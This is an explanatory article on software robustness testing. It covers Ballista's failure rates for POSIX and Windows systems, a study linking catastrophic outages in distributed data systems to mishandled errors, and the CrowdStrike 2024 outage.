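Suppose a test calls `write` to put 16 bytes into a file open only for reading. If 14 systems return EBADF and the fifteenth reports writing 16 bytes, the comparison picks out the fifteenth. Nobody has to look up what POSIX requires of `write`, so the method works equally well for all 233 functions.

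Comparing systems can raise false alarms, however, because an error code on one system does not prove that the others should have returned one. When `write` receives a null buffer and a length of zero, a system that checks the length first returns normally, and one that checks the buffer first may return an error. Both are reasonable, but the comparison would count a Silent failure against the system that returned normally. If one system wrongly rejects a valid request, every system that correctly accepts it is also suspected of a Silent failure.

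The same test can also check different things on different systems. An address just past the end of a buffer may be on a forbidden page on one computer and in ordinary memory on another, depending on the page size and where the system placed the buffer. The first system can report an error that the second cannot detect.

The method also misses any mistake that all the systems share. If none of them rejects an invalid input, they all report success and the comparison treats the input as valid. This would be rare if the systems made their mistakes independently, but evidence from other software suggests they do not. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post, examines an experiment in which people separately wrote versions of the same program. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input in about 127 cases, but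 this happened in 1,255. The post reports the same pattern in programs written by language models, with 426 shared failures among the Pascal versions, compared with the 6 expected if failures were independent.

These figures count cases in which at least two versions failed, whereas the comparison misses a Silent failure only if every system makes the same mistake. With 15 systems, that is less likely than the figures might suggest. But operating systems are not fully separate products. Kropp and colleagues, for example, used the same family of GNU compilers and libraries on Linux and LynxOS, and two systems that take a function from the same library share its mistakes.

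False alarms raise the estimate and shared mistakes lower it, so the true figure could be higher or lower. Checking a sample of the suspected failures by hand against the POSIX standard can show how common false alarms are. Finding shared mistakes is harder, because it means checking tests that every system appeared to pass.

Comparing systems helps less with Hindering failures. A call with several invalid arguments can correctly report an error for any of them, so two systems may return different error codes only because they check the arguments in a different order.

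A system's estimated Silent failure rate also depends on which other systems are in the comparison. If a single error code is enough to raise suspicion, adding a stricter system to the group can turn other systems' apparent successes into suspected Silent failures, even though those systems have not changed. Requiring several systems to return an error would reduce false alarms, but would also miss failures that only one system reported. Silent failure rates from different groups of systems are therefore not directly comparable.

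## What the operating-system tests found

Between 1997 and 2000, the Carnegie Mellon group tested steadily larger sets of operating systems. An older version of the Mach operating system had produced 92 Catastrophic failures, but the five systems that Koopman and colleagues reported on in 1997, including a newer release of Mach, produced none. Those tests covered only a handful of calls. Ballista made it practical to test a system's whole set of POSIX functions.

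### Ten POSIX systems in 1998

Kropp and colleagues ran Ballista on ten systems, testing whichever of the 233 POSIX functions each vendor supplied. The table lists the systems from the lowest normalized failure rate to the highest. The raw rate is the number of Abort and Restart failures divided by the number of tests.

| System | Functions tested | Functions with a failure | Tests | Raw rate | Normalized rate |
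|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIX 4.1 | 186 | 42% | 64,009 | 18.1% | 9.99% |
| LynxOS 2.4.0 | 223 | 49% | 76,462 | 19.1% | 11.89% |
| Linux 2.0.18 | 190 | 45% | 64,513 | 18.6% | 12.54% |
| Irix 6.2 | 226 | 42% | 91,470 | 16.5% | 12.62% |
| HP-UX 10.20 | 186 | 51% | 54,996 | 19.5% | 13.05% |
| SunOS 5.5 | 233 | 45% | 92,658 | 16.6% | 14.55% |
| Digital Unix 4.0 | 233 | 53% | 92,658 | 19.8% | 15.07% |
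| NetBSD 1.3 | 182 | 54% | 60,627 | 24.7% | 16.39% |
| FreeBSD 2.2.5 | 175 | 56% | 57,755 | 25.8% | 20.28% |
| QNX 4.24 | 206 | 63% | 74,893 | 30.6% | 22.69% |

Between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test, depending on the system. A function that failed one test in 3,000 counts as much in this figure as one that failed every test. On Digital Unix, only two functions failed every test, `longjmp` and `siglongjmp`, which make a program jump to a location that the caller supplies. Almost any invalid location will crash the program.

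Nearly all the failures were Abort failures. Nine of the ten systems had fewer than 100 Restart failures each, and QNX had 655.

Three systems also had one function each that could crash the whole machine when called by an ordinary program running outside the kernel. The functions were `munmap` on Irix, `mmap` on HP-UX, and `setpgid` on LynxOS. `mmap` makes a file's contents available as memory, and `setpgid` assigns a process to a group. On HP-UX, the call caused a panic, in which the kernel stops because it has detected an internal problem, and the machine then rebooted itself.

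The failure rates leave out Catastrophic failures, so LynxOS has the second-lowest normalized rate of the ten systems even though a single call could crash it. Anyone choosing a system for critical equipment would need to look at the failure rate and the Catastrophic failures separately.

### How the normalized rate works

Some functions have thousands of tests and others only a few, because Ballista tries every combination of argument values. In a raw count, the functions with many arguments swamp the rest. Kropp and colleagues therefore worked out a failure rate for each function and averaged those rates, giving every function the same weight. If there are N functions, and function i fails fᵢ of its tᵢ tests, then:

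`normalized rate = (f₁/t₁ + f₂/t₂ + … + f_N/t_N) / N`

`raw rate = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_N)`

In a system with just two functions, `read` might have 3,120 tests and `close`, whose only argument is a file descriptor, might have 13. If `read` fails 1,248 tests and `close` fails none, the raw rate is 1,248 / 3,133, or 39.8%, almost the same as the 40% for `read` alone. The normalized rate is the average of 40% and 0%, or 20%.

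Normalizing lowered the rate on all ten systems, from 18.1% to 9.99% on AIX and from 30.6% to 22.69% on QNX. This means functions with many tests failed more often than those with few. One likely reason is that a function with more arguments has more ways to fail. If a third of the test values for a pointer crash any function that uses it, a function with one such pointer fails 33% of its tests, and a function with two fails 1 − (2/3)², or 56%.

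The choice of average also affects the ranking. Irix has the lowest raw rate but only the fourth-lowest normalized rate, and SunOS falls from second to sixth. NetBSD, FreeBSD and QNX have the three highest rates under both measures. Normalizing also widens the gap between AIX and QNX, which have the lowest and highest normalized rates, from a factor of 1.7 to 2.3.

Normalizing doesn't make systems that offer different functions fully comparable. AIX's average covers 186 functions and Digital Unix's covers 233. If the 47 functions missing from AIX tend to be fragile, AIX looks better for not having them. Comparing only the functions that both systems supply would remove this effect.

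### Fifteen POSIX systems in 2000

Koopman and DeVale extended the tests to 15 systems and reported the results differently, as shares of the tests with exceptional inputs:

- 55% to 76% produced an error code, depending on the system.
- 18% to 33% ended the call abnormally, which corresponds to an Abort failure.
- Roughly 6% to 19% gave no sign of an error, which corresponds to a Silent failure.

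A single call could crash five of the systems completely. The most common causes of failure were illegal pointers, numeric overflows and reading past the end of a file.

The published range for abnormal endings rose from 9.99% to 22.69% in 1998 to 18% to 33% in 2000, but this is not evidence that operating systems became less robust, because the figures have different denominators. Only the 1998 rates include tests in which every argument was valid, which lowers them because such calls seldom fail. If 60 of a function's 100 tests have exceptional inputs and 15 of those crash, the function fails 15% of all its tests and 25% of its exceptional ones. The set of systems had also changed, so the ends of the two ranges may belong to different systems.

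| Published range | What it is a share of |
|---|---|
| 42% to 63% (1998) | Functions, counting any that failed at least one test |
| 9.99% to 22.69% (1998) | All tests, including those with valid inputs, averaged over functions |
| 18% to 33% (2000) | Tests with exceptional inputs |

The Silent figure is the least certain of the 2000 results because it comes from comparing the systems with one another, which can produce false alarms and miss mistakes the systems share. It is still large enough to matter. The worst results for the three outcomes (55% error codes, 33% abnormal endings and 19% silence) can't all belong to one system, because they add up to 107%. Some systems must therefore do comparatively badly on crashes and others on silence. A ranking based only on crashes and hangs, like the one from 1998, would not show this difference.

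Koopman and DeVale also found that about 1% to 3% of tests exposed failures to implement behavior that POSIX defines for unusual situations. A vendor can't easily dismiss these failures as misuse by the caller, because the standard specifies what should have happened.

### Windows and Linux

By 2000, Microsoft Windows was running in critical equipment, but there was little quantitative data on its robustness. In *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API*, Shelton, Koopman and Devale (2000) ran more than two million Ballista tests on 237 functions and system calls across six variants of Windows, and ran similar tests on Linux.

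Very simple programs could crash Windows 95, 98 and CE completely, through several different functions. The tests did not crash Windows NT, Windows 2000 or Linux.

When a program passed bad arguments to an operating-system call, Linux was significantly better than Windows NT and Windows 2000, the two sturdier versions of Windows, at responding in a way the program could recover from. But both Windows versions were more robust than Linux with glibc, the GNU C library, on C library functions, which are ready-made routines for tasks such as copying text.

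A single average for each system would have hidden this reversal and depended on how many library functions were on the list. The same caution applies to the POSIX results, because the 233 functions include many library routines, such as `sqrt` for square roots and `strcat` for joining two strings, and each counts as much as `read`. Linux's 12.54% therefore measures the kernel and the GNU library together, and a programmer who mostly makes system calls might see a different rate.

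Shelton and colleagues cautioned against choosing an operating system on the basis of one set of tests.

### The dispute over Abort failures

Most of the failures in these studies are Abort failures, so the interpretation of the results depends heavily on whether a crash caused by a bad argument is the operating system's fault. Many programmers would say it isn't, because a program that passes an invalid pointer already contains a bug, and POSIX allows the system to respond by killing it. Some functions, such as `strcat`, have no return value reserved for errors, so they could hardly do anything but crash.

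Ballista can't settle this, because it doesn't distinguish inputs for which POSIX requires an error from those for which POSIX leaves the behaviour open. Kropp and colleagues treated both as invalid, which spared them from studying 233 specifications. A 20% failure rate could therefore consist largely of crashes that the standard permits.

As noted earlier, QNX's vendor sided with the programmers. Koopman and colleagues thought the many Abort failures on QNX reflected past testing that put little emphasis on exceptional conditions. Stratus, whose FTX system did much better, seemed to have tested normal and exceptional conditions with equal care.

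The Carnegie Mellon group replied to the objection, among other things, that real applications are seldom free of bugs, so an operating system will receive invalid requests whoever is to blame. It also argued that after a crash, the application can no longer choose to retry, switch to a backup or shut down in an orderly way. A desktop user can restart the program and carry on, but the group was writing for designers who put desktop software into equipment where that may not be possible.

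Kropp and colleagues accepted that `longjmp` could reasonably crash, but thought that most of the other functions that failed could plausibly have returned error codes for a broad range of exceptional inputs.

These replies give buyers good reason to care about Abort failures, but they don't show that vendors were wrong to allow them. POSIX leaves the choice to the vendor, and a crash during development reveals a bug that an unchecked error code would hide. The objection doesn't excuse Catastrophic failures, though, since one faulty program should not be able to bring down all the others, and it doesn't apply where POSIX specifies what the function must do.

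In a later blog post, *Mutation Testing* (Koopman, 2016), the project's leader wrote that robustness testing assumes some other part of the system has a bug and sends bad data, so the tester has to decide how likely that is and whether it would be acceptable for the component to misbehave when it happens. Koopman added that his group had found many situations in which the results mattered, even in systems that were not safety-critical.

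A more direct answer is to find out whether bad data can reach the function in practice. *Robustness Inside Out Testing* (Katz, Zizyte and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that starts with a failure in a single unit of code and works outwards to an input at the system's external interface that triggers it. If someone outside the system can cause the crash, blaming the caller is no longer a useful response. This method takes more work than running Ballista, but it produces evidence that the owner of the code can act on. The paper also gives an example of a bug in a real system that existing techniques would not have found.

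The dispute helps explain why no standard robustness score emerged. The prologue to *Dependability Benchmarking for Computer Systems* (Kanoun and Spainhower, 2008), which Kanoun and Spainhower wrote with Koopman and Henrique Madeira, describes a benchmark as an agreement between computer vendors and their customers. Performance benchmarks had reached that status, but no dependability benchmark had. Vendors who regard Abort failures as the customer's problem have no reason to accept a score that consists mainly of them.

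### What hardening costs

Developers could end much of this dispute by making functions check their arguments, but they usually object that doing so is too slow or impractical. DeVale and Koopman (2002) tested both objections in *Robust Software* by hardening three systems. Robustness improved at least fivefold, and the hardened software was usually less than 2% slower and almost always less than 5% slower.

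Armando Fox describes how this was done in *Notes from E-commerce Dependability Workshop at DSN 2002*, his notes from a workshop where the work was presented. The compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, inserts checks that examine a function's inputs before the function does anything irreversible. For example, a check might test a pointer before the function copies data to the address it holds. Programmers can supply their own checks for more complicated data structures.

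Checking the same pointer on every call would be wasteful when a program uses it thousands of times in a row. The hardened software therefore keeps a record of values that have passed a check and doesn't check them again. This is safe only while those values stay valid, so the system has to discard its record of a check if the program frees the memory.

The measurements weaken the argument that checks are too slow, but they cover only three systems, and "nearly every case" implies that some slowdowns exceeded 5%. Programmers still have to write the checks for custom data structures and make callers respond sensibly to the new error codes.

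DeVale and Koopman suggested, as a third reason for fragile software, that developers may not know how fragile theirs is. They asked three professional development groups to estimate the robustness of their own software. Two groups' estimates were somewhat accurate, and the third's were further off. Three groups are too few to say how common such misjudgements are, but the result fits Koopman's later remark in *Mutation Testing* that software is typically not robust unless someone has tested it for robustness.

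### Limits of the failure rates

The normalized rate can be read as the probability that a call will fail only if we assume that every function is equally likely to be called and every combination of test values is equally likely to occur. A null buffer, for example, appears in 208 of Ballista's 3,120 tests of `write`, or one in fifteen, but few real programs pass one that often.

To predict how often an application would fail, an engineer would have to weight each function by how often the application calls it and each input by how often the application passes it. This weighting could change how two systems rank. If one system crashes on null pointers and the other on addresses just past the end of a buffer, the better choice depends on which of these mistakes the application makes. Kropp and colleagues considered weighting functions by frequency of use but decided against it for a general-purpose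 result because applications vary so widely. They stated that robustness testing does not aim to predict failure rates in normal operation.

They also noted that the rates measure only individual functions, not protection elsewhere. A system that restarts crashed programs automatically, or runs every request on two machines, may cope well with functions that abort.

The published rates also exclude failures that Ballista's hand-picked values and single calls miss, so they might understate how fragile a function is. But they overstate the practical importance of that fragility when the failures come from inputs that real programs hardly ever produce. Because these errors don't cancel predictably, the rates are better for comparing systems on the same tests than for measuring reliability.

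Ballista also tests only how a system responds to faults in the programs that call it, not bugs in the system itself. In *A Methodology to Efficiently Compare Operating System Stability*, van der Kouwe, Giuffrida and colleagues put artificial faults inside Linux and MINIX 3 to see how well each system contained them. The faults imitated common programming mistakes, such as an array index that is off by one. Each run activated a single fault while the system carried out a workload. Before and after the workload, they connected to the machine over a network and tried to create a file. If this worked before but not after, they concluded that the fault had made the system unstable. They discarded runs in which the first attempt failed, reasoning that developers would have noticed such an obvious bug before release.

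A system could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. Careful argument checks don't contain a bug deeper in the kernel, and a kernel that isolates its own faults may still kill any program that passes it a bad pointer.

The Ballista figures are also old. Linux 2.0.18 and Windows 98 are long out of use, and a buyer can't assume the 1998 ranking still holds. Kalakech and colleagues found similar robustness in Windows NT4, 2000 and XP, which suggests that the large gap among Microsoft's systems was between the Windows 95 family and the NT family, not between successive versions of NT.

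## Error handling as the cause of catastrophic failures in distributed systems

Ballista counts a call that returns an error code as a pass, whatever the calling program then does with it. Yuan and colleagues studied what happens next by working out how failures reported by users had developed from their original faults.

The study examined distributed systems, in which many computers, called nodes, work together over a network to provide one service. It covered five open-source systems that organisations widely use to store and analyse data. Cassandra and HBase are databases, HDFS (the Hadoop Distributed File System) spreads files over many machines, Hadoop MapReduce analyses large data sets, and Redis keeps data in memory for fast access. Redis is written in C and the other four in Java.

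The designers of all five systems expected individual nodes to crash. In four of the systems, a master node directs the others, and another node takes over if it fails, while Cassandra has no master. An outage that affects every user therefore means that these protections did not work.

### Choosing the failures

The developers of each system keep a database of tickets, which record reported problems, the discussion about them and the fixes. Yuan and colleagues considered only tickets from 2010 or later with one of the top three priorities ("Blocker", "Critical" or "Major"). They dropped tickets that the same person had reported and agreed to fix, because those had probably come from testing. They then picked about 40 of the remaining tickets at random for each system.

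| System | Reported failures | Sampled | Catastrophic | Catastrophic share of sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 3,923 | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| HBase | 5,804 | 41 | 21 | 51% |
| HDFS | 2,828 | 41 | 9 | 22% |
| MapReduce | 3,469 | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| Redis | 1,192 | 38 | 8 | 21% |
| Total | 17,216 | 198 | 48 | 24% |

The researchers read the ticket, logs, code and patch for each failure, and reproduced 73 of the failures. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on a diagnosis. The group also published its diagnoses as a dataset, *An Analysis of Production Failures in Distributed Data-intensive Systems*, so other researchers can check them.

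Tickets mostly record software bugs, while users tend to post about configuration mistakes on discussion forums. Yuan and colleagues left out the forums because their records are less reliable, so they drew no conclusions about how common each kind of initial fault is.

They called a failure catastrophic if it prevented all or most users from accessing the system normally. In practice, this meant that the whole cluster (the group of nodes providing the service) went down or hung, or that all or most of the users' data was lost. This definition differs from the Catastrophic class of the CRASH scale.

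The definition leaves out some serious problems. If a bug left every block of data with too few copies, for example, the failure did not count, because users could still read and write. A master node crash also did not count if the operators had switched off the mechanism for replacing the node.

Of the 48 catastrophic failures, 19 lost data or risked losing it, 17 were unexpected shutdowns, 9 were hangs and 2 were severe slowdowns. Only one gave users incorrect results, compared with 44 of the 198 sampled failures.

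### From a signalled error to an outage

In 44 of the 48 catastrophic failures (92%), the initial fault produced a non-fatal error that the software signalled explicitly, for example by raising an exception. The handler dealt with that error incorrectly, and the whole service failed. Incorrect handling played a part in only 25% of the failures that were not catastrophic.

The other four catastrophic failures did not fit this pattern. In three of them, the servers mistakenly sent fatal exceptions, and the clients (the programs using the service) handled these correctly by stopping. In the fourth, a bug disabled the caching of network address lookups and slowed the system drastically.

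The developers had checked for the error in every case but one, an unchecked return value from a system call in Redis. Yuan and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of file systems that found many unchecked errors. One likely reason for the difference is that Java's compiler forces programmers to deal with many kinds of exception, though it can't ensure that they do so sensibly.

The mistakes in the handlers break down as follows. The paper gives percentages, and the counts are the whole numbers that fit them best.

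| What was wrong with the handler | Share of the 48 | Count |
|---|---|---|
| It ignored the error or only logged it | 25% | 12 |
| It shut down the cluster because of an over-catch | 8% | 4 |
| It contained a "TODO" or similar note in place of a response | 2% | 1 |
| It would have failed whenever it ran | 23% | 11 |
| It had a complex bug | 34% | 16 |
| Total | 92% | 44 |

A reviewer who didn't know the system could spot the mistakes in the top three rows, which make up 35% of the catastrophic failures. The only "TODO" case was in MapReduce. When the component that allocates machines to jobs restarted, which happened rarely, the handler wrote a log message but did no cleanup. Jobs hung, and a user reported having to log in to each of 4,000 nodes to kill the leftover processes.

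The 23% are specific to one system, but a test that made the handler run would have exposed them. In one HBase case, an unusual sequence of events, including a server failure, caused an exception when the master tried to record that a region (a portion of a table) was open. The handler aborted the master, which took down the cluster. Any test that produced that exception would also have aborted the master.

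The 34% are cases in which the developers had written a reasonable handler but had not anticipated a particular situation.

### Three cases

#### The HBase region split

When a region grows past a set size, HBase splits it in two. It first deletes the old region's entry from the table that lists all regions, and then creates the new ones.

In one failure, an unreliable file system caused an exception while a region was being split. The handler only logged that the split had failed. By then the old region's entry was gone and the new regions did not exist, so users lost the data. The developers fixed the bug by making the handler retry the split.

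An administrator who read the log could learn what had gone wrong, but logging the error did nothing to protect the data. Yuan and colleagues therefore count a handler that only logs an error as one that ignores it. In the sampled catastrophic failures, the developers had logged every ignored error except the one in Redis.

#### The HDFS over-catch

HDFS stores data on machines called DataNodes, while a NameNode keeps track of which machine holds what. Each DataNode has to register with the NameNode. In outline, the code was:

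`try { registerDatanode(); } catch (Throwable t) { exit(); }`

In Java, a handler for a broad class of exceptions also catches every narrower class within it, and `Throwable` is the broadest class. The programmers wanted a DataNode to exit only if it was running the wrong version of the software, which is a sensible reason to exit because retrying would not change the version.

A glitch in the NameNode then caused registration to raise a different exception, `RemoteException`. The handler caught that too, and every DataNode in the cluster shut down. As on Ariane 5, the software applied a response meant for one kind of error to every kind, and no machine was left to take over because they all ran the same code.

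The developers added a separate handler that retries after a `RemoteException`. Yuan and colleagues still consider the repaired code bad practice, because the handler for `Throwable` remains and will catch any new exception that a later change introduces. Catching only the version exception would be safer.

#### The corrupt client

HDFS keeps several copies of each block of data on different DataNodes. It also stores a checksum, a short number computed from the data, so that a client can tell whether a block has changed. If the data does not match the checksum, the client reports that copy to the NameNode as corrupt and reads another copy.

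One client had faulty memory that corrupted nearly every block it read. When the checksum did not match, the client reported a good copy as bad, then did the same with the second and third copies. The NameNode accepted each report without having the DataNodes check their copies. Once it had marked all three as bad, it treated the block as lost and no other client could read it, so one faulty machine caused massive data loss for everyone.

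The handler works well for the usual checksum error, in which one copy has gone bad on one disk, so a test that simulated this error would have passed. To find the bug, a tester would have had to imagine a client that was itself corrupting the data, and Yuan and colleagues accept that errors like this are the hardest to test for.

### Rare sequences of events

Developers had tested these systems thoroughly with unit tests (small automated tests of individual parts), bug-finding tools and random error injection, but this testing did not catch the sampled failures.

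Most of the failures needed an unusual combination of events. In 77% of all 198 failures, at least two events had to occur, such as writing to a file and then adding a node, and the order mattered in 88% of those. More than half involved starting a service, and 24% involved a node that the others could not reach. About 38% occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time.

The failures were much easier to reproduce once someone knew the sequence of events that caused them. Ninety per cent needed no more than three events, and 98% could occur on three nodes or fewer, although the systems often run on hundreds or thousands. Some 74% happened every time the right events occurred in the right order. Yuan and colleagues judged that a unit test could reproduce 77%.

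This helps explain how a handler that fails every time it runs can remain in widely used software. The developers are unlikely to see the failure until the rare sequence occurs in a user's live system.

### What follows from the 92%

The 92% figure is the share of outages caused by mishandled errors. A developer deciding how much attention error handlers deserve also needs to know how often a mishandled error leads to an outage. Yuan and colleagues did not report the figures that follow, which are estimates for the sampled tickets calculated from their published numbers.

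Of the 150 failures that were not catastrophic, 25% is about 38. Adding the 44 catastrophic ones gives about 82 failures in which an error was handled badly:

| | Catastrophic | Not catastrophic | Share catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handled badly | 44 | about 38 | 54% |
| Other failures | 4 | about 112 | 3% |

A failure in the sample was therefore roughly 16 times as likely to be catastrophic if it involved bad error handling. Counting a few borderline cases differently would not remove so large a difference.

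However, the sample contains only failures that someone noticed and reported, so 54% is not the probability that a mishandled error will bring down a running system. Mishandled errors that did no visible damage produced no tickets. If ten mishandled errors went unnoticed for each one that led to a ticket, the probability would be about 5%. The sample also omits the many errors that software catches and handles properly, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge.

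The number of catastrophic failures is also small. If we treat the 48 as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for 44 of 48 is about 80% to 97%, a large majority even at the low end. The figure for simple mistakes, 17 of 48, is less precise, with an interval of about 23% to 50%.

HBase accounted for 21 of the 48 catastrophic failures, though it made up only a fifth of the sample. Four of the 48 did not involve bad error handling. Even if all four were outside HBase, 23 of the 27 catastrophic failures in the other systems, or 85%, did involve it, so the main finding does not depend on HBase. The breakdown by kind of mistake might, since the habits of one group of programmers could explain much of it.

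The overall share of failures that were catastrophic depends heavily on HBase, where it was 51%, compared with 17% for the other four systems together. The researchers drew about the same number of tickets from each system, so HBase makes up a smaller share of the sample than of the ticket databases. If each system were weighted by its number of reported failures, HBase would account for about 62% of the catastrophic failures.

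### Whether the definition is too broad

A blog post titled *Paper review* praises the study but argues that the 92% comes from a vague definition of incorrect error handling. It points out that every plane crash is a landing problem if "incorrect landing" is defined loosely enough. In Java, almost any fault eventually shows up as an exception, so some handler can usually be blamed. The post adds that the right response to an error is sometimes drastic, such as resetting nodes, and may itself count as a catastrophic failure.

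Yuan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They conceded that handlers can reach most of the code in a real distributed system, so one could describe most bugs as bad error handling. But they argued that a reader can find many of these bugs by looking only at the handlers, and that there are not many handlers to look at. HDFS, for example, has 2,652 catch blocks.

This answer is convincing for the 17 simple mistakes, because an empty handler is an error-handling bug under any definition, but much less convincing for the 16 complex ones. The corrupt client exposed a flaw in how HDFS determines whom to trust, which an engineer could reasonably call a design fault. Without the complex bugs, the share of catastrophic failures attributed to error handling falls from 92% to 58%.

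The non-catastrophic failures also count against the objection. A definition loose enough to cover almost any bug should have covered most of them, but it covered a quarter. Some difference between the two groups is to be expected, though, because in a system built to survive the loss of a node, a single fault can hardly cause a complete outage unless recovery goes wrong.

*Paper review* agrees that the simple mistakes were easy to detect, but suggests that the 23% may seem easy to detect only in hindsight. The reviewer still found the bug that made the HBase master abort on a rare exception tricky after reading the explanation.

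A tester doesn't need to recreate the rare sequence of events, because fault injection can raise the exception directly. But the tester then sees the master shut down after an error, which is the correct response to some errors. To know that it was wrong in this case, the tester has to understand what the exception meant.

### Earlier and later studies

Other researchers have also found that error handling causes a disproportionate share of serious failures, but their comparable figures are all below 92%. *Software defects and their impact on system availability* (Sullivan and Chillarege, 1991) examines defects reported between 1986 and 1989 in MVS, IBM's mainframe operating system. According to Yuan and colleagues, incorrect error recovery caused 21% of the MVS failures and 36% of those with high impact.

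The 21% for MVS covers all failures, so the comparable figure for the distributed systems is the share of all 198 failures, about 41%, rather than the 25% for non-catastrophic failures. Bad error handling was 1.7 times as common among serious failures as among all failures in MVS, and the same ratio for the distributed systems was 2.2.

Memory corruption was another major source of serious failures in MVS. Sullivan and Chillarege found that defects that caused it had a much higher impact on average than other defects. Java prevents most errors of this kind, which may partly explain why error handling stands out so clearly in a sample drawn mainly from Java systems.

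Studies that classify failures by their first cause produce quite different lists. Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, used data from three large internet services. Yuan and colleagues summarise their main finding as that operator mistakes dominate. This is compatible with the role of error handling in catastrophic failures, because an operator's mistake can start a failure that a bad error handler then allows to spread.

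*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) used news stories and companies' own reports to study 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015. These sources gave no cause for 355 of the outages. Among the known causes, upgrades accounted for 16%, network problems for 15%, bugs for 15% and configuration for 10%, but the paper has no category for error handling.

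Gunawi and colleagues' explanation of how these causes led to outages is nevertheless close to that of Yuan and colleagues. Most of the services had spare equipment, which should have covered many of the faults. Gunawi and colleagues argue that spare equipment helps only if the system detects the fault, the code that switches to the backup works, and the backup itself works. Each of these steps had failed in some of the outages they studied.

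In a "recovery storm", the response to an error creates so much extra work that it makes the problem worse. Yuan and colleagues give an example from Amazon's cloud service in 2011. A configuration change sent heavy traffic to a network that could not carry it, and storage nodes lost contact with the copies of their data. The nodes searched for space to make new copies. When they found none, they kept searching without slowing down enough, which added to the traffic.

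Gunawi and colleagues appear to describe the same outage, which they attribute to configuration and load, while Yuan and colleagues cite it as an example of incorrect error handling. Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference shows how much the percentages in such studies depend on which step in the chain of events the researchers count.

*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* by Liu, Lu and colleagues, a study of high-severity incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, gives a much lower figure. According to a summary of the same name by Colyer (2019), software bugs caused 112 incidents between March and September 2018, about 40% of the total. Of these 112, 31% involved faults and error handling, and 21% arose when one component changed its data format and others did not.

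Not all of the 31% match the pattern that Yuan and colleagues describe. The clear matches are the 43% of these fault-related incidents, or about 13% of the 112, in which a component reported an error that the rest of the system could not handle. In another 29%, a component hung without being detected, and in 17%, data became corrupted and no check was in place to detect it. Error handlers could not respond in those cases because no part of the software had signalled an error.

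The gap between 13% and 92% may have several causes. Azure's incidents were severe but did not have to affect most users to be counted. Microsoft also restarts nodes and injects other faults during testing, which probably removes some bad error handlers before release, although Hadoop's developers also had a tool for injecting errors.

The researchers also classified bugs differently. In one example from the Azure study, a service that used to return a success code and an empty list when it found nothing began to return a 404 error instead, which broke programs that relied on the old response. This counts as a data-format bug in the Azure study, but Yuan and colleagues might have counted it as the mishandling of a harmless error.

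Discussing the Azure results on his blog, Mytton assumes that other cloud providers are in a similar position because their engineering is likely to be similar. But the figures vary so much with the method that one company's are weak evidence about another's.

Of the handlers that contributed to the Azure incidents, 35% ignored the error, 35% over-reacted to it and 30% contained bugs, such as infinite loops. In the 2014 sample, 12 of the 44 badly handled errors (27%) were ignored, which is not far from the Azure figure.

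Chen, Dou and colleagues, in *Understanding Exception-Related Bugs in Large-Scale Cloud Systems*, looked more closely at the handlers. They searched the tickets of six systems, including all four Java systems in the 2014 study, for fixed bugs that mentioned exceptions. From 4,802 results they selected 210 bugs in how programs created, passed on or handled exceptions. Because they selected only bugs involving exceptions, their sample can't show what share of outages bad handling causes.

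It does show that such bugs are often serious, as about 74% affected the system's availability or the integrity of its data. HBase accounted for 44% of the cases, the same share as among the catastrophic failures studied in 2014, although it made up only a third of the search results.

The most common mistake that Chen and colleagues report is a response that is too general for the exception, which caused 41% of the bugs. This figure is not directly comparable to the 8% for over-catches in the 2014 study, because Yuan and colleagues counted only over-catches that shut down a whole cluster, while Chen and colleagues counted overly general handling whatever its effect. In about a third of their cases, the handler gave the same response to exceptions with different kinds of causes, as the HDFS handler did when it treated a temporary glitch like a wrong software version.

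## Recent outages that began with an invalid input

After an outage, operators of large online services often publish a post-mortem that explains what went wrong and what they will change. Outages at CrowdStrike in 2024, Google Cloud in 2025 and Cloudflare in 2025 and 2026 all began with an invalid input. These four cases were chosen because they began this way, so they don't show how common such outages are. Other large outages, at Amazon and Google, had different causes.

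Operators write their own post-mortems, and outsiders can rarely check them. CrowdStrike published part of a crash record and Cloudflare published the faulty code from its 2026 outage, but Google described its fault only in words.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon is security software that runs on customers' computers. On Windows, part of it runs inside the kernel to see and block attacks early, so a crash there brings down the whole machine. Between updates to the program itself, CrowdStrike sends out channel files, which contain patterns for Falcon to match against activity on the computer.

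In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the feature's definition listed 21 fields, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20. This did no harm at first because every channel file had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value.

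On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a file with a real pattern in the 21st field. The crash then followed in these steps:

1. Before release, a validator compared the file with the definition. Both had 21 fields, so the file passed.
2. On customers' machines, the next relevant notification from Windows caused Falcon to match the new patterns.
3. Falcon looked up the 21st entry in a list of 20 pointers and picked up whatever came next in memory.
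4. The code checked whether this pointer was null. It wasn't, so the code tried to read from that address.
5. The address was invalid, and Windows stopped the machine.

The instruction that failed, `mov r9d,dword ptr [r8]`, loads data from the address in `r8`. The null check just before it did not catch the bad address, because a pointer can be invalid without being null. The code needed a bounds check, which compares the requested position with the length of the list.

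CrowdStrike's fault was a failure to reject bad input, first in the validator and then in Falcon. No error handler had a chance to run. According to the Windows debugger's notes on the crash, exception handling can't protect a program from this kind of invalid memory reference. The failure was Catastrophic on the CRASH scale.

CrowdStrike had tested the feature, but all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field, and the stress test also used patterns that matched any value. The wildcard hid the missing value, just as a zero length hides a null buffer in a call to `write`. CrowdStrike's internal tests of new versions also included fuzzing and fault injection. Microsoft's certification tests used the channel files current at the time, none of which used the 21st field until July 2024.

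CrowdStrike released a corrected file a little over an hour after the crashes began. Machines that crashed while starting up could not receive it, so someone had to start each one in safe mode and delete the bad file. By 29 July, ten days after the outage, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

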